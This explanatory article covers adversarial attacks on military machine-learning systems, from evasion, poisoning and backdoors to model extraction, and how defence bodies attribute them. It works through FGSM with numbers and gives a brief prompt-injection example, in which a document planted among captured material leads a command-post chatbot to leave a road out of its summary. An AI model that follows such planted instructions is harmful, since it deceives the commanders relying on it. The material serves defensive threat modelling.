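# State attackers and attack attribution in the threat models of defence organisations that use machine learning

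## Machine learning in defence, attacks on it, and three levels of attribution

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use machine-learning models to find targets, sort intelligence and advise commanders. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from a large set of examples and stores them as numbers called parameters. Such models make mistakes that their builders did not foresee, and an enemy who studies a model can cause those mistakes deliberately. People who plan for this write a threat model, which describes who may attack a system, what they want, what access, knowledge and resources they have, and which attacks the defence must withstand. A defence organisation's threat model includes state attackers, which are government services or groups that a government directs or pays. Attribution is the work of establishing who was behind an attack after it has happened.

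### What armed forces use the models for

Image recognition is the use closest to the fighting. Ukraine's defence ministry runs automatic target detection on more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to its release *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, which Janes dates to 10 August. The 70% is the ministry's own figure, and without a count of false alarms an operator cannot tell how far to trust a detection. Similar software also steers weapons. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian strike drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres of flight.

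Further from the front, commanders use decision-support software, which gathers and ranks information for them. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 programme for labelling drone imagery. It draws on satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to mark possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles (Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). Palantir says that people still select and approve the targets. Maven's users increased from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). At a conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign against Iran. Stanley was praising his own programme, and "helping" could cover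 anything from finding a target to passing on its coordinates.

Far more people use chatbots. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models, offers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Of the department's 3 million personnel, 1.7 million have used it, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Stanley gave a higher figure of up to 2 million people a week, which is inconsistent with a total of 1.7 million. Much of this use is office work on an unclassified network, but the department plans to put similar models on its secret and top-secret networks too.

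### A vehicle detector on a surveillance drone

A single imaginary drone can show how the attacks work. It flies along a front line with a camera and a vehicle detector, a model that draws a box around anything resembling a vehicle in each video frame and gives the box a score. Each of the drone's parts has a real counterpart in the field or on the market.

The drone's supplier, a private company, trained the detector on labelled frames, pictures in which someone has marked the vehicles, and sold it to the army. The Ukrainian ministry has assembled 5 million such frames on a platform called Avengers Labs, most of them from its DELTA combat system. They show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and other drones. Ukraine now licenses the platform to companies like this supplier, after checking, among other things, that their owners and managers have no ties to Russia.

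Prism A-ISR, a system for reconnaissance drones from the American company Teledyne FLIR, is a close model for the imaginary drone's onboard hardware. InternetUA's *Новий штучний інтелект для дронів відстежує до 16 цілей без допомоги оператора* (2026), which relays the maker's claims, reports that it runs on NVIDIA and Qualcomm processors, follows up to 16 targets at once and does all its processing on board, so the drone need not keep sending video to the ground. This helps when the enemy jams the radio link, but a drone that transmits only bounding boxes and confidence scores leaves investigators no picture of what fooled it. The imaginary drone therefore records its footage.

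In RBC-Ukraine's *Розробник БпЛА пояснив, як машинний зір знижує навантаження на операторів розвіддронів*, a project manager at the drone maker TAF Industries describes software for reconnaissance drones that highlights shapes resembling vehicles or camouflaged positions, in case a tired crew misses them. Analysts at the command post also review the video and compare it with other intelligence. An enemy who fools the detector therefore still has to deceive the crew and the analysts, whereas there is no such check during a strike drone's last 500 metres.

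### The attacks

Once the drone flies missions, its detector is a deployed model, meaning a trained model in operational use. Some attacks happen only after deployment, and others happen long before it. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, described several such attacks on a hypothetical system that recognises enemy armoured vehicles, and most of their examples also apply to the drone.

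An evasion attack targets a deployed model by altering what reaches its camera. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong, and the perturbation is the difference between that input and the original. The crudest version requires no mathematics. If the detector was trained on images of tanks in desert camouflage, the enemy can repaint its tanks in woodland camouflage.

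Poisoning alters the data that a model learns from or consults, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. In the West Point example, an enemy that expects surveillance paints a red star on its vehicles in peacetime. Photographs of them go into the training set, and the detector learns to treat the star as a feature of armoured vehicles. When war starts, the enemy removes the stars and perhaps paints some on civilian lorries. The attacker never touches a computer, which matters when looking for evidence of the attack.

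A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present. The drone's detector might find every vehicle in every acceptance test but ignore any lorry with a particular checked tarpaulin on its roof. An attacker can insert a backdoor by poisoning, or by changing the parameters directly at the supplier. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find it because the testers don't know which trigger to try.

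Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to many queries. Engineers call it distillation when the answers are used to train another model. Starck and his co-authors imagine an enemy that sends out different types of vehicles and watches which ones provoke a response. They concede that this takes time and uses up vehicles. In the drone's case, the results would also be unclear, because the enemy sees only whether shells arrive, which depends on a crew and a commander as well as the detector. Testing a captured drone on a workbench would be faster. With the same kind of access, an attacker can attempt an inference attack, which tests whether a given picture was in the training set. If the picture shows a new and secret weapon, the weapon's owner learns from a positive result that it is no longer secret.

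Prompt injection targets language models, so it does not apply to the detector. The attacker plants text in material that a language model will read, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. If the command post has a chatbot that summarises the drone's detections together with captured documents, an attacker could plant an instruction in one of those documents to leave a certain road out of the summary.

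*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Repainting a tank relies on a guess about the training data. An attacker who can do calculations on the model has something much more exact. The simplest such method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015:

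x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the original frame, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and x' is the adversarial example. The correct answer, y, is "vehicle". L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. Its gradient, ∇ₓ L, gives for each pixel how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of each of those numbers, +1 or −1. The attacker then changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

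A simple linear detector shows why such small changes suffice. Let it take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, multiply each of the 10,000 values by a weight, add up the results and report a vehicle when the total is above zero. Suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and set ε at 2/255, two steps on the usual scale of brightness, which few people would notice. To hide a vehicle the attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one. Every pixel then pushes the score down by 2/255 × 0.01, which is next to nothing, but there are 10,000 of them:

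10,000 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.78

A frame that scored 0.5, a clear detection, now scores about −0.28, so the detector misses the vehicle. This calculation assumes that no pixel is already fully black or white. Random noise of the same strength, which moves each pixel up or down by chance, would typically shift the score by only about 0.008, a hundred times less, because most of the changes would cancel out. A detector can therefore cope well with a dirty lens and a poor radio link and still be very vulnerable to someone who knows its weights. With weights of the same size, an image twice as wide and twice as high gives the attacker four times the shift.

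Real detectors are not linear, so a direction that is right for the original frame may be wrong once the frame has changed slightly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and bringing the image back within ε of the original whenever it moves further away. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) sets no fixed limit. It searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, minimising the size of the change together with a penalty for failing to fool the model.

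These procedures leave different traces, which an investigator can use as clues. FGSM shifts nearly every pixel by exactly ε, while C&W tends to make small, uneven changes.

### What the attacker has to know

Computing the gradient directly requires the model's parameters, so FGSM in its plain form is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of those parameters. A black-box attacker can only observe the model's outputs and has to find useful perturbations by submitting many slightly different images and comparing the scores.

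Bastian (2022), in *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a briefing from the Army Cyber Institute, writes that an enemy could gain white-box access by working out which open-source components the developers used or by getting into the code base without permission. His examples of black-box access are a remote service that answers repeated queries and a captured device whose analytics are sealed inside hardened hardware. The surveillance drone could fall into either category. If it comes down behind enemy lines, the enemy can show it pictures and read off the boxes as long as the protection on its processor holds, and gets the parameters if that protection fails.

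Bastian adds a "hidden box", where the attacker has no access at all and must rely on assumptions about how the defender trains and uses its models. The attacker can then only attempt a transfer attack. This involves building or downloading a surrogate model to stand in for the target, computing the perturbation on it with full white-box knowledge, and using the result against the real model in the hope that both make the same mistake.

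Perturbations made on a surrogate model often work against the deployed model too. Bastian reports a face recognition test that used a ResNet50 neural network as the deployed model and a DenseNet121 network as the attacker's surrogate. The testers trained the two on separate parts of one face collection, made FGSM perturbations on the surrogate and measured the deployed model on 100,000 pairs of images. Its performance fell substantially, although the two networks had different designs and no training images in common. The test was still easier for the attacker than an attack on a drone's detector would be. Both sets of training data came from the same collection, whereas an enemy building a surrogate for the drone's detector would have to guess the altitude, camera and season of the training frames. The testers also fed the altered images directly into the model, whereas an enemy on the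 ground would have to apply the perturbation to a real object, such as a lorry.

### Three levels of attribution

Suppose a supply column drives under the drone with printed panels on the lorries' roofs, and the detector draws no boxes. An analyst reviewing the recording spots the lorries, and a patrol later brings in one of the panels. The question of who did it has at least three answers, which require different evidence.

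Tool attribution identifies the algorithm, the settings and the source model behind the attack. Here a laboratory might conclude that somebody made the pattern with PGD on a detector that is free to download. Researchers have tested in experiments how well such matching works. But even a perfect match does not identify the attacker, because an army and a student can both run PGD from the same public software library. Bastian demonstrated one such library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which is meant for testing models and already contained 39 attack modules in 2022.

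Operator attribution identifies the people, group or machines that carried out the attack. The panel alone is rarely enough for this, so defenders need other evidence, such as a seized laptop containing the design files, an intercepted message or a print shop's records. If the laptop leads to a small engineering firm, the defenders know who made the panel, but not whether a government ordered it, whether the firm sells to several governments, or whether someone stole the design.

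State attribution identifies the government responsible for an attack. It depends on evidence of orders, payment or control, which analysis of an image's pixels cannot provide.

An investigation also doesn't have to work through the levels in that order. If the lorries in the column carry a known army's soldiers, the defenders can immediately name the state that used the panels, without knowing which algorithm made them or who ran it. By contrast, if an engineer finds a backdoor in the detector a year after delivery, the only evidence is the altered parameters and a list of everyone who could have accessed them. The defenders may learn from the trigger how the backdoor works, but not whether a bribed employee of the supplier or an intruder planted it, or which foreign service, if any, was responsible.

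Attackers can also work against each level of attribution separately. Bastian lists avoiding "detection and attribution" among the adversary's objectives in both of his briefing's worked assessments, one of software that tracks propaganda and one of software that ranks alerts on a computer network. The briefing gives no recorded case of this, but it is a reasonable planning assumption. The makers of the panel could compute it on a surrogate that a third country's laboratories are known to favour, and leave that country's language in the design files. This would be a false flag, evidence planted so that the blame falls on someone else. A laboratory could then identify the algorithm and the surrogate correctly and still help to accuse the wrong government.

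## What a defence organisation gains by knowing who attacked

Attribution occupies scarce specialists and can take months, so a defence organisation has to ask what it would do differently if it knew who attacked. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible, and argues that which of them matters depends on the decision-maker's goal. Finding the machine or the person is operator attribution, and finding a responsible government is state attribution. Lin was writing about computer intrusions and has no category for tool attribution, which is enough for several decisions about an attacked model.

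### Repairs, leaks and spies

An engineer who has to repair the drone's detector mostly needs tool attribution, and the attacker's nationality makes no difference to the repair. If a laboratory finds that somebody computed the pattern on the lorries' roof panels with PGD on a freely available detector, the engineers can generate thousands of similar patterns on the same detector, add them to the training frames with the lorries correctly marked, and retrain. If the enemy only repainted its lorries, the engineers need pictures of lorries in the new paint. A backdoor is harder to repair, because further training may leave it in place, and the army may have to start again from clean data or go to another supplier.

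Finding a leak or a spy requires operator attribution, though the first hint may come from the tool. If a panel fools the drone's own detector far better than it fools any public detector, this suggests that the panel's makers had the parameters of the drone's detector. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, apply the same reasoning to computer networks. They advise investigators to consider an insider more likely when an attack required hard-to-get proprietary knowledge, and never to rule one out at the start. Their main example of such knowledge is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet's makers knew detailed technical parameters of the machines at Natanz.

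That kind of clue shortens the list of suspects without showing how the knowledge got out. A bribed employee could have leaked the drone's parameters, an intruder could have stolen them from the supplier, or the enemy could have extracted them from a drone that came down behind its lines. Depending on the cause, the army would have the employee arrested, have the network rebuilt or protect the drone's processor better, and the wrong choice would not stop the leak.

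### What an answer is worth: a calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much knowing whether a model has leaked can be worth. After the drone misses the column, the army estimates a 0.3 probability that the enemy has the detector's parameters. Otherwise, the enemy designed the panels to fool a public surrogate model, and they happened to fool the real detector too.

The army can retrain the detector at a cost of 1 and keep flying. Retraining solves the problem if nothing leaked. If the old parameters leaked, the enemy will obtain the new ones by the same route, and the army will lose a further 40 in missed columns and their consequences. The army can instead withdraw the detector and hold an inquiry, which costs 10 in all and closes any leak.

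| Decision | Cost if there was no leak (probability 0.7) | Cost if there was a leak (probability 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain and keep flying | 1 | 41 |
| Withdraw and hold an inquiry | 10 | 10 |

Without attribution, retraining the model has an expected loss of 1 + 0.3 × 40 = 13, while withdrawing it has a loss of 10. The army should therefore withdraw the model, even though there is a 70% chance that the inquiry will find nothing.

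Now suppose a laboratory can tell with certainty whether the attacker worked from the drone's own model. The army then retrains when there was no leak and withdraws when there was one:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7

Perfect attribution is therefore worth 6.3, the difference between 10 and 3.7.

A real laboratory makes mistakes. Let its test give the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not there was a leak. It reports a leak with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and the army withdraws at a cost of 10. With probability 0.62 it reports no leak, and the army retrains at a cost of 1. In some of those cases, with an overall probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, there was a leak after all and the army loses the further 40. The expected cost is

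0.38 × 10 + 0.62 × 1 + 0.06 × 40 ≈ 6.8

The imperfect test still reduces the army's expected loss by about 3.2, so the army should use it only if the total loss from running it, including the delay, is no more than that. If switching the detector off while the laboratory worked meant a loss of 4, the army would do better to withdraw at once. A test that is right less than about 60% of the time has no value here, even if it is free and instant, because the army would withdraw whatever the result. After such a test reported no leak, the chance of one would still be above 22.5%, the point at which withdrawal becomes the option with the lower expected loss.

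For a firm that would lose only 5 by carrying on after a leak, retraining has an expected cost of 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. If the firm learns for certain that there was a leak, retraining costs 6 and withdrawal still costs 10, so it retrains anyway. Attribution, however accurate, is worth nothing to this firm because it would not change the firm's decision. With these costs, attribution can change the decision only if the loss from carrying on after a leak exceeds 9.

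By the same logic, defence bodies may value attribution more than most firms do. They can lose much more from a wrong decision, since an enemy who stole one model will probably use the same route again during the same war. They also have more decisions that depend on who attacked, such as whether to arrest a spy, warn an ally or retaliate, whereas a firm can usually only repair its product and perhaps go to the police. Rid and Buchanan describe how victims without obvious damage, including government agencies, often improve their defences generally and skip the expensive investigation. An army that would retrain its model whoever the attacker was gains no more from attribution than a firm that would do the same. Conversely, a company whose model is its main asset may gain as much from attribution as a defence body.

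States can also identify attackers more reliably, because they can collect evidence that few companies could. In 1998 American officials discovered intrusions, later known as Moonlight Maze, into defence, energy and space agencies. According to Rid and Buchanan, investigators began with traces on the computers, then added intercepted communications, human sources and past overhead imagery of suspect buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. From this evidence they attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

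The calculation leaves out the enemy's reaction. An enemy who has stolen the parameters may work on a public model to hide the theft, so a test that is 80% accurate on a laboratory's own examples could be much less accurate in the field.

### Campaigns and warnings to allies

An army that has found one panel does not know whether a single brigade devised it or it belongs to a programme along the whole front. To find out, the army can compare panels from different sectors and check whether their makers used the same algorithm, settings and surrogate model. This requires tool attribution and some operator attribution, but the army does not need to name the group behind the panels.

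A shared feature is stronger evidence of a common maker when it is rare. Rid and Buchanan point out that researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet and a later piece of malware, Duqu, because the two shared key modules whose code was not widely available. Similarly, two panels made with the default settings of a public library could easily come from unrelated groups, while an unusual modification in both would be a much better sign of a common maker. Specialists disagree about such groupings. Keromytis (2017), in *Enhanced Attribution*, a briefing on a programme he managed at the American military research agency DARPA, showed a single campaign that three security companies had assigned to four different sets of intrusions, because each company had worked from different evidence.

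Linking incidents is worth the effort because an attack on one victim may be preparation for an attack on another. In 2011 intruders broke into the security firm RSA and compromised SecurID, a login system it sold to governments and businesses. Intruders then reportedly used the compromised system to break into the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Similarly, a theft of labelled frames from the drone's supplier might look like ordinary crime until panels tailored to the detector appear at the front months later.

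Allies who fly the same detector need to know the pattern, the affected version and the repair. They can act on this information without knowing who attacked. In 2013 the security company Kaspersky published reports on two espionage operations, MiniDuke and Icefog, without naming even a suspected country, and Rid and Buchanan note that both operations disappeared afterwards. Naming a state helps an ally judge whether it is likely to be the next target. A government must also name the state if it wants its allies to join in an accusation. States increasingly coordinate their public attributions, according to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, and a careful partner will want to see evidence before signing.

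### Prosecution, sanctions and lawful responses

Prosecutors charge individuals, so they need operator attribution that names a person. Some charges also require evidence about a government. If someone in the United States steals the detector's parameters as a trade secret, a charge of economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents (Eichensehr 2020). In May 2014 American prosecutors brought this and other charges against five serving officers of a Chinese military unit, who were out of reach in China, and listed six victim organisations. Sanctions on a government or its agencies depend on state attribution, and the government imposing them may never learn which individuals carried out the attack.

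A response by one state against another raises questions of international law. The rules most often used are the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A state is responsible for an act if the act is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The acts of its armed forces and other organs count as its own, even when an officer exceeds orders. The acts of a private group count if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

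A state's control over an attacker is hard to prove. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and equipping a rebel force did not by themselves make the United States responsible for everything the force did. To be responsible, the United States would have needed effective control of the specific operations. So a government that pays a hacking group a retainer is not automatically responsible in law for a backdoor the group puts into a drone's detector. An investigator would look for evidence that the government ordered the backdoor or that its officers supervised the work. But a defence organisation can treat the group as a state attacker in its threat model on much weaker evidence than a court would want.

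Lin compares a computer intrusion with a missile fired from a warship in peacetime. If the ship's captain acted on his own, his government has to show this, for instance by prosecuting him or sharing its orders to the ship. Governments accept this partly because warships carry national markings and historically only states could build such weapons. Malicious code and printed panels carry no such markings, and people outside governments can make them. Lin imagines a Chinese citizen in Greece who attacks an American military computer. The attacker belongs to a Russian criminal group whose leader has a friend in Russian intelligence. One could plausibly blame the group, China, Greece or Russia, and without an agreed convention the choice is partly political.

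Even knowing for certain which state attacked may not give the victim any new lawful response. In war, camouflage and decoys are permitted ruses, so an army that hides its lorries under adversarial panels normally breaks no rule, and its enemy may already attack the lorries as military targets. Marking civilian lorries so that the detector takes them for armour would be much harder to justify legally. States disagree about which peacetime intrusions breach international law. A state that has suffered a breach may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, to make the responsible state stop or repair the harm. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must target that state. A government that takes them against the wrong state commits a breach itself, so its response is lawful only if the attribution is correct.

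### Deterrence

Attribution is supposed to deter attacks because a government that expects to be exposed and punished may decide not to attack. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, examined this with a mathematical model called the blame game and concluded that better attribution often fails to deter.

The game has two players, an attacker and a victim. The attacker first decides whether to attack, which would bring it a gain G. If it attacks, the victim decides whether to blame it. Some attackers are vulnerable to blame and would suffer a loss l, because the victim can strike back or because exposure would damage them politically. Others lose nothing. A knowledgeable victim knows whether the attacker is vulnerable. Other victims have only v, their estimate of the probability that it is, because they cannot attribute the attack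 convincingly or cannot judge how vulnerable the attacker is.

If the victim blames a vulnerable attacker, it gains g. If it blames an invulnerable one, it pays C, since it looks powerless or suffers retaliation. Silence costs n, because its own public will ask why it did nothing. (A knowledgeable victim pays more for silence and less for a failed accusation.) A victim without knowledge therefore expects v × g − (1 − v) × C from blaming and −n from silence, and it should blame when

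v > (C − n) / (g + C)

If C = 6, g = 4 and n = 1 (again invented numbers), the threshold is 5/10, so the victim should blame the attacker only if it thinks the attacker is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If an angry public raises n, the loss from staying silent, to 4, the threshold falls to 2/10. The victim now has reason to make an accusation it would have withheld before, although it has learned nothing new about the attack.

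A vulnerable attacker estimates the probability k that the victim is knowledgeable. If the victim will blame only when it is knowledgeable, the attacker expects a payoff of G − k × l, where G is its gain from attacking and l is its loss if blamed. It therefore attacks when k is below G/l. With a gain of 4 and a loss of 10, it attacks if it thinks the chance of a knowledgeable victim is under 40%.

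Attribution cannot deter two kinds of attacker in this game. An invulnerable attacker always attacks, however much the victim knows. A vulnerable attacker attacks even when it is certain of exposure if it gains more from the attack than it loses from being blamed. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its ability to attribute attacks, and that effective deterrence requires reducing the attacker's gain or increasing its loss from blame.

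The equations of Edwards and colleagues allow an exception. If the attacker is vulnerable and would lose more from blame than it gains, raising its estimate k from 30% to 50% in the example stops the attack. But k is the attacker's belief, so an attribution capability that the victim keeps completely secret has no deterrent effect. Edwards and colleagues add that peace could become more stable if both sides improved their technical attribution, while a large imbalance between them raises the risk of conflict. Lin similarly argues that an attacker can never be fully confident of staying hidden, and that deterrence depends on this doubt.

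The historical cases in the paper illustrate its model but do not test it. After Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, for example, the Syrian government did not immediately acknowledge the attack or blame Israel. This fits a knowledgeable victim facing an invulnerable attacker, where accusing the attacker without retaliating would have harmed the victim more than staying silent. But Edwards and colleagues have no independent measure of these harms and infer them largely from what the governments did, so almost any behaviour could fit some set of values.

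In the drone example, the model suggests that attribution will deter little in open war. An army already condemned for invading its neighbour loses almost nothing more when that neighbour blames it for printed panels. A government that plants a backdoor in peacetime, in equipment sold to its trading partners, has more to lose from being named. Rid and Buchanan warn that states may stop fearing exposure if governments keep naming attackers without consequences.

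### Arguments against relying on attribution

Many engineers would rather spend the money on robustness, meaning a detector that gives the right answer even when someone tampers with its input. Such a detector resists a student and an army equally well, so nobody has to know who attacked. These engineers are right where the repair costs little and is the same in every case, as for the firm in the calculation. Mueller, writing on attribution, deterrence and accountability, replies that security at best lengthens the search for a vulnerability, and that without attribution attackers have no deterrent. *The blame game* supports only part of this reply, because attribution deters only some attackers, and stronger defences can also deter by reducing the gain from an attack. For an army, the better reply is that robustness does not do everything attribution does. Engineers train a detector to withstand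 the kinds of change they anticipate, so other changes may still cause errors. Robustness also does not identify an employee who sells the detector's parameters, so he stays in his job.

War weakens the case for state attribution in another way, because there is usually little doubt about who is attacking. Soldiers wear uniforms and weapons often carry markings. Rid and Buchanan observe that Syria could have recognised raiding Israeli jets by their type and flight path without identifying the pilots. But even when the soldiers in the lorries reveal which state is attacking, the drone's owners still have to choose a repair and find out whether their model leaked, and attribution was valuable in the calculation because of those decisions. The owners may also want to know whether a third country designed the panels, or whether a fault in the detector dates from before the war.

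Political context can also mislead. Rid and Buchanan mention the flood of traffic that disabled Estonian websites in 2007 as a case where the political situation may make the attacker seem obvious in hindsight, but they add that such cases are probably exceptions. Edwards and colleagues use the same incident to show that attribution can be difficult. Russia was accused first and denied responsibility, and the person Estonia eventually fined was an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity. Hostility between two countries is evidence about motive, but it doesn't establish who ordered an attack, or whether anyone did.

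Intelligence officers worry that if a government publishes an intercepted message as proof, the enemy will learn which channel to stop using. This is a serious objection to publication, but many uses of attribution don't require it. An army can retrain a detector, arrest an employee and brief an ally in private. When a government does want to accuse someone openly, it can look for other evidence of the same fact. DARPA started its Enhanced Attribution programme in 2016 partly for this purpose. In Keromytis's example, an agency has identified an intruder by secret monitoring, and then finds that the password used in the intrusion matches the intruder's LinkedIn password, which thieves had already stolen and leaked. The agency can publish the match without revealing the monitoring. A diagram in DARPA's *Enhanced Attribution*, a version of the briefing cleared for public release, shows "shareable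 information" as a product of the work. Such substitute evidence is usually weaker than the original, and outsiders may find it less convincing than officials who know the rest do.

Withholding evidence also has disadvantages. On 7 October 2016 two American agencies announced that the Russian government was behind the theft and release of Democratic Party documents. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* records that their statement contained no evidence for this, so readers could only decide whether to trust the agencies. Rid and Buchanan argue that openness makes an accusation more credible, lets outside experts improve it and helps other potential victims protect themselves. Publishing evidence can also disrupt the attacker. The operators of an espionage campaign called Careto dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. When the security company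 Mandiant published a report on a Chinese military unit in 2013, the unit's known activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until nearly 160 days after exposure. But the disruption was temporary, and defenders who had been quietly watching such an operation would have lost their view of it. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* treats the decision to publish as a series of trade-offs that involve the wider political situation and the positions of allies.

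A wrong accusation could do more harm than the original attack. Edwards and colleagues show how this can happen between two states that have both refrained from attacking. A third party attacks one of them, or an accident looks like an attack. The victim wrongly blames its rival, which may then have reason to strike back. An attacker can start this sequence deliberately with a false flag. However, governments also make accusations when their evidence is poor, especially under public pressure, as the falling threshold in the blame game illustrates. Investigators who can show that the evidence does not support an accusation may prevent one.

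Defence organisations can reduce the danger further by matching the response to their confidence. In the drone calculation, a false report of a leak adds 9 to the loss, the difference between an unnecessary withdrawal and a simple retraining, so the army can reasonably act on a test that is often wrong. A strike on another country would need far better evidence. Rid and Buchanan recommend that governments express their uncertainty in words of probability, as intelligence analysts do, but Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that only a few public attributions gave a level of confidence. None of this fully answers the objection when leaders feel they must respond within days. As Rid and Buchanan acknowledge, political events can move faster than an investigation, and hurried attribution is likely to be worse.

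### DARPA's programme for reversing deceptions

In July 2020 DARPA announced a programme to recover attackers' tools from the attacks themselves, covering both attacks on machine-learning models and faked media meant for people. The notice, *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020), describes the aim as automatically identifying the "toolchains" behind such attacks, meaning the series of tools and processes that produced them. On attribution, DARPA claimed only that recovering these tools provides information that "may aid in identifying an adversary". In the terms used here, RED was a programme for tool attribution, and DARPA hoped the results would help with the levels above.

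Under the plan, researchers would first develop algorithms that recognise toolchains, then build databases of toolchains large enough to support attribution and defence. In the longer term, the techniques were meant to need little or no prior knowledge of a toolchain, learn its signature from a few attacks, group related attacks into families and cope with the volume of information on the internet (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2020). Such a database would be most useful for linking incidents. An analyst who had one panel could search for others with the same signature, much as investigators search for malware that shares code.

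Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* describes DARPA's example of an attacker who secretly alters a video before an intelligence analyst sees it, perhaps changing a person's identity so that the analyst blames someone else. DARPA's RED programme would isolate the altered part and compare it with the output of known tools. DARPA expected this to give clues about the attacker's goals and skill, and about the best defences. A slightly modified public toolchain could indicate someone able to adapt existing tools, while an entirely unknown one might come from a highly skilled attacker with considerable resources.

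The skill shown in an attack is weak evidence of who carried it out. A state attacker can choose a public tool because thousands of people use it, and a new method may come from a doctoral student. DARPA allowed for this in its wording, and also expected real toolchains to include tools for obscuring the deception.

Matt Turek managed the programme at the start, with proposals due on 30 July 2020. DOT&E's *RED* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's office for operational testing dated 9 May 2022, names Bruce Draper as project lead and still describes the databases as yet to be developed. DARPA's *RED*, the programme's own web page, describes the work in the present tense and mentions no results, end date or successor, so it does not show whether any analyst ever received a working database of toolchains.

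## Describing a state attacker in a threat model

The army put the probability of a leak at 0.3 when it weighed retraining the drone's detector against withdrawing it. A planner defending that estimate has to say who could have taken the detector's parameters, by what route, and what they would have had to spend or risk. A threat model records these assumptions so that colleagues can dispute them before an attack and investigators can start from them afterwards. It also gives planners a common basis for comparing attacks. In his thesis at the US Marine Corps University, *Negative, suppression is VOID*, Strom (2021) described how an adversary could use adversarial examples and poisoning, then compared the strength of the two on simulated data.

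### The entries, in order

A threat model starts with what the organisation is protecting. For the drone, this includes the detector's parameters, the labelled frames and the recorded footage, but correct detections matter most. Even if an army keeps the parameters secret, an attacker can still use paint to cause detection errors.

The attacker's aim comes next, because two attackers may want opposite things from the same detector. One may want its lorries to go undetected. Another may want the detector to mark farm trailers as targets, so that the army wastes shells and its crews stop trusting the software. An attacker who plans to steal the detector and use it would want it to work well.

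Access covers everything the attacker can touch, alter or observe. Anyone on the ground can alter what the camera sees, but only someone inside the supplier or its network can alter the training frames. Knowledge needs a separate entry because an attacker can have either one without the other. An enemy may learn from a conference talk which public dataset the supplier used. It may also capture a drone and learn very little from it, because the protection on the processor works.

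Resources are the people, money and equipment available for the operation. Patience is how long the attacker will wait for a result, and it changes which attacks make sense. For example, a backdoor that will reach the front with next year's software is too late to help a brigade that has to move supplies on Thursday.

The last entry, tolerance of being caught, is the easiest to forget. An army already at war has little to fear from blame, but an intelligence service with an agent at a supplier would lose that agent if the attack were exposed. The service may therefore leave a backdoor unused for years, saving it for an important occasion.

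### RAND's levels of attacker and of defence

For the resources entry, planners can use the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research institute RAND of how attackers might steal a model's weights (its parameters). The study sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level that should stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to the theft of research ideas.

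| Level | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Who works at this level | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 |
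| OC4 | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities | SL5 |

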